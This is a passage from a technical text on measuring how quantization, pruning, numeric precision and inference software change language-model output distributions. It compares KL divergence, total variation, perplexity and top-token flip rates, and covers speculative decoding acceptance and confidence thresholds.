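| Forward KL | 0.00025 | 0.053 | 0.102 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00025 | 0.061 | 0.102 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.00006 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.20 |
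| Entropy before and after | 1.157, 1.157 | 1.142, 1.308 | 1.142, 1.142 |

The KL in case (b) is more than 200 times the KL in case (a), yet (a) changes the output of greedy decoding and (b) does not. Entropy changes only in case (b), where the effective number of choices rises from 3.1 to 3.7. Cases (a) and (c) reassign the same four probabilities to different tokens, which leaves entropy unchanged even though (c) moves a fifth of the probability. None of these numbers can be calculated from the others, so reporting only one omits information.

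### Why perplexity can stay put

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of a text's actual tokens. The perplexity ratio divides the altered model's perplexity by the original's. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its logarithm is

$$\log\frac{\text{PPL}_Q}{\text{PPL}_P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}$$

In a text of two tokens, the original model might give each token a probability of 0.4, while the altered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The two probabilities multiply to 0.16 under both models, so both perplexities are 2.5, even though one probability has doubled and the other has halved.

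Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for every token of Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, under four quantization schemes. The changes looked like symmetric noise, and they argue that any amount of symmetric noise leaves perplexity unchanged, which slightly overstates the point. The sum above, averaged over tokens drawn from *P*, is the KL, which is never negative, so perplexity must rise on text that the original model sampled itself. The rise is small because it grows with the square of the noise. If log-probabilities typically move by 0.1 in either direction, the KL is about 0.005 and perplexity rises by about half a percent. On text written by people, the original model's own prediction errors can outweigh this increase, and the altered model may have the lower perplexity.

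### Five statistics for one model

The program llama.cpp runs quantized models on ordinary computers, and it can calculate most of these metrics. Its documentation page, llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, includes results for Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta. By the project's convention the test text is Wikitext-2, and the reference is the 16-bit model:

| Format | Perplexity ratio | Mean KL | Typical change in the actual token's probability | Same top token |
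|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 1.0004 | 0.0014 | 1.2 points | 97.7% |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 1.0035 | 0.0055 | 2.3 points | 96.0% |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 1.028 | 0.031 | 5.5 points | 91.9% |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 1.565 | 0.445 | 21.4 points | 71.1% |

(The typical change is the root mean square, in percentage points.) The formats rank in the same order in every column, but their effects look much larger in some columns than in others. At 4 bits, perplexity rises by less than 3%, while one top token in twelve changes.

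The documentation also lists percentiles of the change in the actual token's probability and suggests using them to tell noise from loss. At 6 bits, the 1st and 99th percentiles are −6.8 and +6.4 percentage points, a near symmetry that suggests noise. At 4 bits, they are −19.6 and +12.1, and one position in a thousand lost at least 56 points, even though the perplexity ratio was only 1.028 and the mean KL only 0.031.

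Real interventions can score almost the same on some metrics and differ on others. Two 3-bit formats of the same model, q3_K_M and iq3_M, have mean KLs of 0.102 and 0.103 and perplexities of 6.89 and 6.90, but the average probability of the actual token fell by 2.0 percentage points in q3_K_M and by 3.2 in iq3_M.

### Total variation in quantized models

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, each at 16 bits and in five quantized formats from 8 bits down to 2. For each question they compared the full next-token distributions at the end of the prompt, alongside accuracy and answer flips. Two of the formats use about 4 bits. One rounds all the weights the same way, and the other, a mixed format, keeps more bits for the most sensitive parts. On PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, they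 compare as follows:

| Model | 4-bit format | Accuracy (16-bit accuracy) | Answer flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | mixed | 77.1% (77.3%) | 2.7% | 0.052 |
| | uniform | 77.2% | 4.1% | 0.215 |
| Teuken-7B | mixed | 69.2% (68.9%) | 3.4% | 0.136 |
| | uniform | 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.560 |
| Mistral-7B | mixed | 77.6% (78.8%) | 3.3% | 0.009 |
| | uniform | 76.9% | 4.1% | 0.030 |

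Within each model, total variation was three to four times as high for the uniform format, but accuracy barely differed. Jensen-Shannon divergence generally rose with stronger quantization.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Uniform rounding moved 56% of the probability in Teuken and 3% in Mistral, yet the flip rates are similar. Total variation is calculated from the first token after the prompt, while the flip rate depends on the scores of whole options. If the first token after "Answer:" is nearly certain in Mistral, its total variation will be low however much the later tokens change.

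The study also has a case where flips are useless. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the two smallest models answered "True" to everything. Their accuracy was 62.2% and no answer flipped, even at 2 bits. Flips can miss large changes in a model that always gives the same answer.

Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens into broader categories can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If "big" loses 0.1 and "large" gains 0.1, the probability of a category containing both does not change. So the combined probability of all tokens that could begin a refusal, for example, can change by no more than the total variation over the whole vocabulary. This limit does not apply to option scoring, which discards tokens other than the answer options instead of merging them. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.03 and "C" has 0.02, and the two probabilities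 swap. Total variation over the vocabulary is 0.01. After rescaling to those two letters alone, the distribution goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), and total variation is 0.2.

### An empirical scale for KL

Total variation has an obvious meaning at every value, but it is hard to say whether a KL of 0.03 is large. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, looked for reference points. They recorded the total log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 texts, and estimated the KL between two models from how much the difference between their totals varied from text to text. They express it in bits per byte of text, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. These are the medians:

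| Comparison | KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Same design and data, different random seed | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models picked at random | 2.2 |

The quantization figures look far too high. At four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, some 900 times the KL in the llama.cpp results at 8 bits and nearly three times the KL at 2 bits. The models, texts and quantizers differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Part of it may come from the estimate, which squares the total difference over a text, so small differences with the same sign raise it much more than differences that alternate in sign.

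It is also odd that 4-bit quantization is barely worse than 8-bit, and that 8-bit quantization shifted eight Llama 2 models in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between the shifts was 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Kishino and colleagues conclude that quantization has a structured effect, but a difference in how they ran the original and quantized models would produce the same pattern. The comparisons between training steps and between random seeds do not have this problem, so they are more useful reference points.

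### Keeping only the top tokens

For Llama 3, llama.cpp needs a 37-gigabyte file of original logits for Wikitext-2. To save space, evaluators often keep only the top *k* tokens at each position. The usual top-*k* KL discards all other tokens and rescales both distributions to sum to one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) stresses that this is a different quantity from the full KL, not a more efficient way to compute it.

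KL computed over only the top tokens, with their probabilities renormalized, can miss a large change. As an extreme example, suppose (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) becomes (0.25, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30). The original's top two tokens keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so the top-2 KL is zero, even though the full KL is 0.36 and 40% of the probability has moved. Adding a single entry for the combined probability of all other tokens fixes most of this. The KL between the resulting distributions, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.25, 0.15, 0.60), is 0.33. Merging tokens never raises the KL, so a value computed this way is a lower bound on the full KL.

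Another approach is to estimate the tail. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) kept the top logits exact and replaced the rest with a fitted curve. With 100 exact logits, the mean KL between the true and reconstructed distributions was 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the model. With 500 it was 0.02 to 0.03, still about as large as the effect of 4-bit quantization on Llama 3 8B. Some of the error would cancel if an evaluator reconstructed both models the same way, but not necessarily all of it.

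Bounded metrics are safer to truncate. *Focus on the Core* (2026) shows that leaving the tail out of a Jensen-Shannon sum changes the result by at most log 2 times the tail's average probability in the two distributions, so omitting a 5% tail changes it by at most 0.035 nats. Entropy is more sensitive to truncation because a tail with little probability can still contain many tokens. *AdaKP* (2026) computes entropy from the top 20 tokens, which leaves out up to about 5% of the probability. If that 5% were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000, it could add nearly 0.8 nats to the true entropy, almost five times the change in case (b). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) removes the bias from truncated divergences by also drawing one tail token at random and weighting its contribution to represent the whole tail, but this makes the estimate noisier.

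Truncating KL to the top tokens may matter little when ranking quantized versions of one model. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) compared 28 versions of a Qwen model. The rank correlation between KL and benchmark scores was −0.73 with either the top 20 or the top 60 tokens and −0.72 with the full vocabulary, although the full-vocabulary figure was computed on different text.

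### Rounding errors and software faults

A small KL is the sum of much larger terms that nearly cancel. In case (a), terms of 0.010124 and −0.009877 add up to 0.000247. If the shift in probability were ten times smaller, the terms would be about ten times smaller and the result a hundred times smaller. When the shift is small enough, the rounding errors in the terms are larger than the result, which can then come out as zero or negative.

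In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, returns negative KL values. They ran a small Qwen model and several quantized versions on 16,384 tokens of Wikitext-2, using 16-bit arithmetic. For two 8-bit versions, PyTorch's standard KL function understated the mean by 19.0% and 4.4%, and the KL was negative at 30% and 12% of the tokens. With the function's default averaging, the result was exactly zero for both. Another PyTorch function returned infinity for at least 97% of tokens, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for the 16-bit format and became zero.

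Users have regularly reported negative KLs since 2019, and the standard advice is to replace them with zero, which leaves incorrect positive values unchanged. With a corrected function, the means were still wrong, this time 16.5% and 4.4% too high, because the probabilities passed to it had already lost precision. The errors disappeared when Yang and colleagues computed the KL directly from the logits, using a formula in which every term is positive or zero.

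These errors matter most for weak interventions. Quantizing a single layer to 8 bits produced true KLs between 0.00004 and 0.00026, but PyTorch's standard function gave a negative mean KL for 24 of the 28 layers. Engineers use such measurements to decide which layers to leave at full precision. The most common PyTorch setup still picked the right ones, but one alternative got four of the eight layers wrong, and the resulting model's KL was 9.8% higher than it needed to be.

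To save space, llama.cpp stores the original model's logits as 16-bit integers. Comparing the 16-bit model with its own stored logits gives a KL of 0.00055, so storage may account for about 40% of the 0.0014 listed for the 8-bit format. The effect hardly matters at 4 bits, but JohannesGaessler (2024) warns in *perplexity*, the code change that added this check, that it can be significant at 8 and 6 bits.

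### The same weights in different software

Even a perfectly computed KL may not be due to the intervention. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Programs that run the same weights often add in different orders or round at different points. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the consequences for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded the distribution for the first token of the answer to 500 questions and changed one thing at a time:

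| Change | Mean total variation | Mean KL | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit to FP16 arithmetic | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.6% |
| 32-bit to BF16 arithmetic | 0.010 | 0.0008 | 1.8% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50 (BF16) | 0.011 | 0.0009 | 1.0% |
| Hugging Face to vLLM software (BF16) | 0.012 | 0.0011 | 1.0% |
| BF16 weights to 8-bit weights | 0.036 | 0.010 | 3.6% |
| One attention routine to another (BF16) | 0.072 | 0.081 | 8.0% |

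FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 rounds about eight times as coarsely, so its total variation is about eight times as high. Its KL is about 70 times as high, which is close to the square of eight. A ratio between two KLs can therefore make a modest difference look dramatic.

The last row is the most troubling for evaluators. The two attention routines are mathematically equivalent, and in 32-bit arithmetic they always gave the same top token. In BF16, one rounds its intermediate results and the other keeps them at 32 bits. This difference moved twice as much probability as rounding all the weights to 8 bits.

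Even the way one program processes a text can affect KL. Yang and colleagues compared a model that reused stored results from earlier tokens, as programs normally do when generating text, with the same model reading the whole text at once. In BF16, the true KL between the two was 0.0011, nearly the figure llama.cpp lists for an 8-bit Llama 3.

Repeating a run in the same setup will not reveal these effects. When Wu and Xu reran 25 of the questions in each of nine setups, every setup reproduced its own logits exactly. If the original and altered models run in different software, an evaluator has to run the unaltered model in both setups and measure the KL between the two sets of outputs. If the KL between the original and altered models is no larger than this baseline, it may be due entirely to the software.

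## How much divergence changes the top token

Compression reports often give a KL divergence without a token flip rate, so readers have to estimate from the divergence how many top tokens changed. Felicio measured both, along with total variation, on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration were three weight quantizers, three pruning methods, KV cache quantization, removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights. All scoring used teacher forcing, on text from five corpora: arithmetic problems, exam questions, a mix of arithmetic with translated exam questions, Wikipedia passages continued by the model, and real Wikipedia text.

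The flip rate was almost equal to total variation. It grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, but how much it grew depended heavily on the model and the text.

### Why a square root

Suppose an intervention adds a small amount δᵢ to the logit of each token *i*. The logit margin between the first and second choices changes by δ₁ − δ₂, so doubling every δ doubles that change.

KL behaves differently. After the shift, the softmax gives each token a probability of

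$$q_i = \frac{p_i e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}}$$

and substituting this into the definition of KL leaves

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \log\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_i p_i\delta_i$$

For small shifts, the first term is approximately the average shift plus half the variance of the shifts, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the average shift, so

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_P(\delta)$$

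Doubling every δ quadruples the variance and therefore the KL. The approximation has no term proportional to δ because KL is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so no change is a minimum, where the slope is zero. *IO-SVD* (2026), which uses the approximation to compress models, derives it this way. A version derived by He and colleagues includes the temperature *T*, which divides the result by *T*², and it closely followed the measured KL in pruned models.

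The distribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) from the earlier examples can serve as a check. Raising only the second token's logit gives:

| Logit shift | Change in margin | KL | Square root of KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0043 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0176 | 0.133 | 0.090 |

Each time the shift doubles, KL roughly quadruples, while its square root and the total variation roughly double. None of these shifts changes the top token, because the original margin is log(0.50/0.30) = 0.51.

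The last step goes from one position to many. Suppose 5% of the positions in a text have margins below 0.5 nats, spread evenly over that range, and an intervention moves every margin by 0.2 nats in a random direction. Only the 2% of positions with margins below 0.2 can flip, and half of those move the wrong way, so 1% flip. With shifts twice as large, 2% flip and KL is four times as high. In general,

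$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\overline{|\Delta m|}$$

where ρ is the share of positions per nat of margin, close to zero, and the last factor is the average size of the change in margin. The one-half assumes that an intervention narrows margins as often as it widens them. Felicio checked this on 372 of the altered models, and at positions with small margins the median share of narrowing shifts was 50.4%.

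### How well the square root holds

If the flip rate grew exactly as the square root of KL, the exponent would be 0.5. Felicio fitted the exponent separately for each pair of model and corpus, and the averages ranged from 0.48 on real Wikipedia text to 0.53 on arithmetic. The exponent differed reliably from 0.5 in 30 of 52 pairs, though never by much.

The llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B, which come from different software and quantizers, fit the square-root relation fairly well. From the 6-bit format to the 2-bit one, KL rises 81-fold, which predicts a ninefold rise in the share of changed top tokens. The measured rise is about sevenfold.

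The relation held best up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, a range that covers most of Felicio's 4-bit models. Beyond that, flips grew faster than the square root of the KL. When simple rounding cut the weights to 2 bits, 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed. Because that share can't exceed 100%, a formula that keeps rising with KL can't apply near that limit.

For a given model and corpus, all nine kinds of alteration lay close to one curve relating flips to KL, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. A pruned model and a model with random noise in its weights would therefore have about the same number of flips at the same KL. Layer removal was the only clear exception, with about 5% fewer flips than the curve predicted.

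Because the flip rate grows roughly as the square root of KL, halving KL removes only about three flips in ten. For example, Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate a particular 4-bit format. These versions had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary models quantized to the same format, but 55% to 77% of the flip rate.

### Why the text matters

A reported KL is an average over all the tokens in a text, while the square-root relation applies to each token separately. Taking the square root of the average is not the same as averaging the square roots. Consider 100 tokens of prose and 100 tokens of arithmetic, and suppose that each token's chance of flipping is half the square root of its own KL:

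| | Prose | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| KL at each token | 0.01 at all 100 | 0.25 at 4, zero at 96 |
| Average KL | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a flip at each token | 5% at all 100 | 25% at 4, zero at 96 |
| Expected flips | 5 | 1 |

The average KL is the same in both texts, but the prose has five times as many flips. If the KL at the four arithmetic tokens doubled, that text's average would rise to 0.02, but its expected flips would rise only to 1.4. Someone comparing the averages would then judge the prose result more faithful, although it has more than three times as many changed tokens.

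In a worked arithmetic solution, most tokens are nearly certain, and a few account for most of the divergence. We can measure this unevenness by dividing the average of the square roots of the per-token divergences by the square root of their average. The ratio is 1 for the prose above and 0.2 for the arithmetic. Felicio found a difference in the same direction in real corpora, with typical values of 0.75 on Wikipedia text and 0.38 on arithmetic.

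As a result, the number of flips per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and corpora, from 0.13 to 0.57. For a single model, it varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 depending on the text. Unevenness accounted for about 70% of the overall variation.

### Reading total variation as a flip rate

Total variation grows in proportion to the logit shift at each token, so averaging does not distort it in this way. Across the 802 altered models, Felicio found a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, and 95% of the ratios fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore suggests that 4.5% to 6.5% of the top tokens have changed. The ratio was about 1.00 on arithmetic and 1.21 on real Wikipedia text.

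Wu and Xu's figures for Qwen2.5-7B fit this, with a ratio of 1.0 for 8-bit weights and 1.1 for switching between attention routines. The ratio applies to token flips, not to answer flips, which were rare in Teuken-7B despite its high total variation.

To see what the difference means for someone comparing reports, Felicio took pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often the one with more flips had the lower divergence:

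| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same corpus | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different corpora | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and corpora | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is thus a good way to rank several quantizers on one model and one text, but comparing KL values across reports leads to errors. Total variation avoids these errors. Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, was nearly as stable across corpora, and so was √KL when Felicio took the root at each token before averaging, but published reports rarely include either. When both models are available, counting the top-token flips is simplest and takes no more computation than a divergence.

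### What a flip requires

If the top token changes at a position, the total variation there is at least half the original probability margin. This bound involves no approximation.

The proof is short. Let *a* be the original model's top token and *b* the altered model's, so that *q*ᵦ is at least *q*ₐ. The original margin is the gap between *a* and its closest competitor, so it is no larger than *p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ. Adding *q*ᵦ − *q*ₐ, which is not negative, gives

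$$\text{margin} \le p_a - p_b \le (p_a - q_a) + (q_b - p_b)$$

The first bracket is how much probability *a* lost, and the second is how much *b* gained. Total variation is the total probability lost by the tokens that fell, which equals the total gained by the tokens that rose, so neither bracket can exceed it. The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation. If the first choice has a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.05, the top token cannot change unless the total variation is at least 0.425.

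The lemma gives only the movement that a flip requires, which may be almost none, so it doesn't explain the ratio of about one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, swapping them moves 0.0002 and produces a flip, a ratio of 5,000. The earlier fall from 0.95 to 0.40 is a much larger movement but produces no flip.

Averaged over a text, the lemma becomes an upper limit. For any threshold *h*,

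$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h}$$

where *F*(*h*) is the share of positions with a probability margin below *h*. All of those positions might flip. Every other flip needs a total variation of at least *h*/2 at its own position, and the average limits how many positions can have that much. If 10% of positions have margins below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.02, the limit is 10% + 20% = 30%, whereas a ratio near one would mean about 2%. Felicio's altered models reached a median of only 16% of their limits.

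The ratio therefore depends on how the movement is distributed over near-ties and confident choices. Suppose that, in a simplified text, only two tokens compete at each position and the logit margins are evenly spread over the first few nats. With a margin of *m*, the leading token has probability σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and a small shift Δ in the margin changes that probability by |Δ| times the slope of σ. The slope adds up to one-half over all positive margins, because σ rises from one-half at a tie to one. The average total variation is therefore ½ρ|Δ|, which equals the flip rate from the earlier formula, so the ratio is one.

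Real text differs from this case in two ways. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Both effects are stronger where the model is less certain, so they largely cancel. Felicio tested this explanation by adding random noise to the original models' logits and calculating the resulting ratio, which differed from the measured ratio by 4% on average. Random-looking disturbances thus produce a ratio near one, and the interventions in the study happened to disturb the logits in a similar way.

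### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is faster the more closely two models agree. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one run, which takes about as long as generating a single token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced a checking rule that keeps the target's output distribution exactly the same.

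If *P* is the target's distribution and *Q* the draft's, the draft samples a token *i* from *Q*. The target accepts it for certain if *q*ᵢ is no larger than *p*ᵢ, and otherwise with probability *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. The chance of acceptance is then

$$\sum_i q_i \min\left(1, \frac{p_i}{q_i}\right) = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

After a rejection, the decoder draws a replacement from the tokens whose draft probability was too low, in proportion to each token's shortfall. With a target of (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and a draft of (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05), total variation is 0.20 and the target accepts 80% of proposals. Only the first token has a shortfall, so it replaces every rejected one. It appears 30% of the time as an accepted proposal and 20% as a replacement, for a total of 50%, its target probability.

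If acceptances were independent, an acceptance rate of 80% with five proposed tokens would yield 3.7 tokens per run of the target on average. Under greedy decoding, a proposed token is accepted only if it matches the target's own top token, as *TVP* (2026) describes, so the acceptance rate for a single token is one minus the token flip rate. Total variation no longer gives this rate exactly, and whether it still predicts acceptance is an empirical question.

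Felicio tested it in vLLM, a program for serving language models, with two Qwen3 models as targets. The drafts were smaller Qwen3 models and their quantized releases, 12 pairs of target and draft in all. Felicio measured the divergences in advance under teacher forcing and used them to predict greedy acceptance:

| | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, arithmetic | 1.1–2.4% across both tasks | 2.5–5.1% |
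| Average error, code | (as above) | 18–22% |
| Rank correlation with measured acceptance | 0.86–1.00 | 0.60–0.86 |

Using KL divergence to predict changes in the top token requires a fitted coefficient. The coefficients were fitted on text that contained no code, so the predictions for code were poor. When the decoder sampled tokens instead of always choosing the top one, KL predicted acceptance better than total variation did on arithmetic, but far worse on code.

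The small errors for total variation were partly luck. The predictions treated acceptances as independent, but disagreements between two models tend to cluster, so the method overestimated acceptance for every pair. In a larger set of 43 pairs outside vLLM, total variation slightly overestimated flips, which canceled part of that error. A draft with a high acceptance rate is also not necessarily the fastest choice, because speed depends on how quickly the draft runs too. The drafts picked using total variation reached 85% to 100% of the best speedup, and those picked using KL reached 93% to 100%.

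The acceptance probability can also measure fidelity. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, quantized models to a target acceptance probability of 0.99, meaning that two samplers sharing their random numbers in the best possible way would pick the same token 99% of the time. Greedy choices may agree less often. At that target, a version of Qwen3-8B had a different top token at 1.9% of 6,531 positions. These figures cannot test Felicio's ratio, even though 1.9% is nearly twice 1%, because the 0.99 came from different text.

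### Predictions that failed

Felicio developed most of the analysis as the results came in, which makes it easier to find a pattern that will not hold up. So Felicio registered predictions before running two further tests.

The first used Python solutions written by eight of the original models. The exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation met their criteria in all eight. The accepted range for the ratio, 0.76 to 1.29, was so wide that passing meant little, but the measured values were all between 0.98 and 1.05. Three predictions about KL did badly. The expected conversion from KL to total variation at single tokens held in four models, and the predicted number of flips per unit of √KL held in three. The third prediction, that all kinds of alteration would stay within 5.5% of a shared KL curve, failed in every model, and one was off by 43%. That criterion was severe, since only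 38% of the original model-corpus pairs would have met it. Pruning half the weights spread the divergence more evenly over tokens than other alterations did, so the curve predicted too few flips for it.

The second test used three new models and included quantized versions running on real low-precision software, whereas the main study had only simulated compression. The ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 in 37 of the 38 real-software and released versions. On code, however, the typical ratio fell below the registered minimum of 0.99 for two models, trivially for Granite (0.987) but by a meaningful amount for Mistral-Nemo (0.91). When Felicio used a ratio measured on one corpus to predict flips on another, the median error was 10% to 16% for total variation and 34% to 53% for KL. Mistral-Nemo's error exceeded the registered limit of 10%. One common 8-bit format, FP8, remains untested because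 most of its runs produced invalid numbers.

### Ties in 16-bit logits

All these relations fail for very small disturbances, because BF16 logits are so coarse that some top tokens tie exactly and very small margins cannot occur. Felicio found exact ties at a median of 1.2% of greedy steps, and at up to 6.2% for some model-corpus pairs. If a negligible disturbance resolved half of those ties differently, 0.6% of top tokens would change at a KL of almost zero. Felicio computed the final logits at 32 bits for every analysis involving margins.

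Ties between the top two tokens matter even in uncompressed models. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 100 arithmetic problems in BF16 and in FP16. The greedy outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the step the researchers examined, while the median margin between the top two logits was 5.9 in the outputs that matched. Rounding error from earlier layers was about the same in both groups, so the margin determined which outputs changed. Recomputing only the final logits at 32 bits, and only at near-ties, raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but it didn't help with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

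### Steering and fine-tuning

Felicio tested neither steering nor ordinary fine-tuning, but part of the argument should carry over to steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) pushed the activations of four models in random directions and found that KL closely tracked the square of the push's size, as predicted, over a wide range of strengths.

The step from margins to flips is doubtful because it assumes that half the shifts narrow the margin. A steering vector is supposed to favor particular tokens, so its shifts may not split evenly. At the same KL, flips would double if it narrowed every small margin and disappear if it widened every one. Shafran and Geva also found that directions obtained by subtracting average activations, a standard way to make steering vectors, had 90% more effect on the logits than random directions of the same length. Such vectors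 clearly don't act like random disturbances, but the experiment did not count flips, so we don't know whether they cause more or fewer than the assumption predicts, or by how much.

The averaging problem is extreme with fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Distributions barely changed at more than 83% of token positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with another. Like the arithmetic text in the toy example, such a model should have far fewer flips than a quantized model with the same average KL. Total variation avoids this error, but whether it still matches the flip rate depends on where training moved the probability. Even an exact flip count wouldn't show whether the changes were improvements, since models with equal flip rates can differ widely in accuracy.

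## Changes that keep the ranking but alter confidence

Suppose that an intervention changes no top tokens, and even leaves the whole vocabulary in its original order at every position of a test text. It is tempting to conclude that the model will behave as before. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The order of the tokens stays the same after every text the model will have to continue.
2. The decoder's choice of token depends only on that order.
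3. Nothing about the model's behavior matters except the tokens it produces.

### Where the argument works

Under greedy decoding the second premise is true, and a weaker version of the first is enough. The two models only need to have the same top token after each prefix (the text so far) that occurs in the original model's greedy output. Both models start from the same prompt, so if their top tokens match, they generate the same first token and continue from the same longer text. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the full outputs are identical.

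An altered model can therefore have a flip rate of zero on Wikipedia passages and still write different chat replies, because those replies contain other prefixes. Teacher forcing on the original model's greedy output, one of the kinds of text Felicio used, tests the prefixes that occur in its replies. If no top token changes on that output, the altered model will write the same greedy replies to those prompts, barring ties and differences in rounding.

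### Sampling and confidence thresholds

The second premise fails under sampling because the decoder uses the sizes of the probabilities. In the earlier worked example, raising the temperature to 2 more than doubled the last token's probability without changing its rank. Quantization can act much like a higher sampling temperature. A harmful output too rare to appear in a test can become several times more common without rising in rank.

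The third premise fails when another program reads the probabilities. A question-answering system might answer only if the model's top option has a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise pass the question to a person. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a two-option question in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. The original model gives the options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while the quantized model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Both models prefer the same answer, but the system would pass the question to a person when using the original model and answer it when using the quantized one.

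Could the operator just choose a new threshold? That works if every question has two options and the intervention acts like a single change of temperature, because the questions then keep their order from least to most confident. It can fail when some questions have more options than others:

| Original probabilities | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
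| (0.58, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14) | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the probabilities of three weak competitors much more than that of one strong competitor, so confidence on the second question rises above confidence on the first. The options keep their order within each question, but the order of the questions by confidence reverses, so no new threshold can separate them the way the old one did.

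### An answer of two tokens

When answers have more than one token, the chosen answer can change even if every next-token ranking stays the same. Suppose an evaluator scores two-token answers by their joint probability. The first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45. After A, the most likely continuation has probability 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each. After B, the two possible continuations have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

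| | First token | Best continuation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, *T* = 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.275 |
| B, *T* = 1 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.270 |
| A, *T* = 2 | 0.525 | 0.414 | 0.218 |
| B, *T* = 2 | 0.475 | 0.550 | 0.261 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the most likely full answer from one that starts with A to one that starts with B. This happens even though A remains the more likely first token and the continuations after each first token keep their order.

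The cause is the rescaling that makes each next-token distribution sum to one. With temperature *T*, the score of an answer made of tokens *a*₁ and *a*₂ is

$$\frac{\left[\,p(a_1)\,p(a_2 \mid a_1)\,\right]^{1/T}}{Z \cdot Z(a_1)}, \qquad Z(a_1) = \sum_j p(j \mid a_1)^{1/T}$$

where *Z* is the same kind of sum for the first token. The numerator preserves the order of the answers: at temperature 2 it is 0.524 for A and 0.520 for B. *Z* is the same for both. But *Z*(*a*₁) depends on the first token, and here it is 1.71 after A and 1.41 after B. Raising the temperature moves more probability away from the best continuation when its competitors are more numerous, as they are after A.

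A small change in temperature is enough. In this example, B moves ahead at about 1.05. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length doesn't prevent this, because both answers have two tokens. Greedy decoding still produces the answer starting with A at any temperature, but a beam search that keeps two candidates would switch. Lettered scoring isn't affected, because the probabilities of all the letters come from a single distribution.

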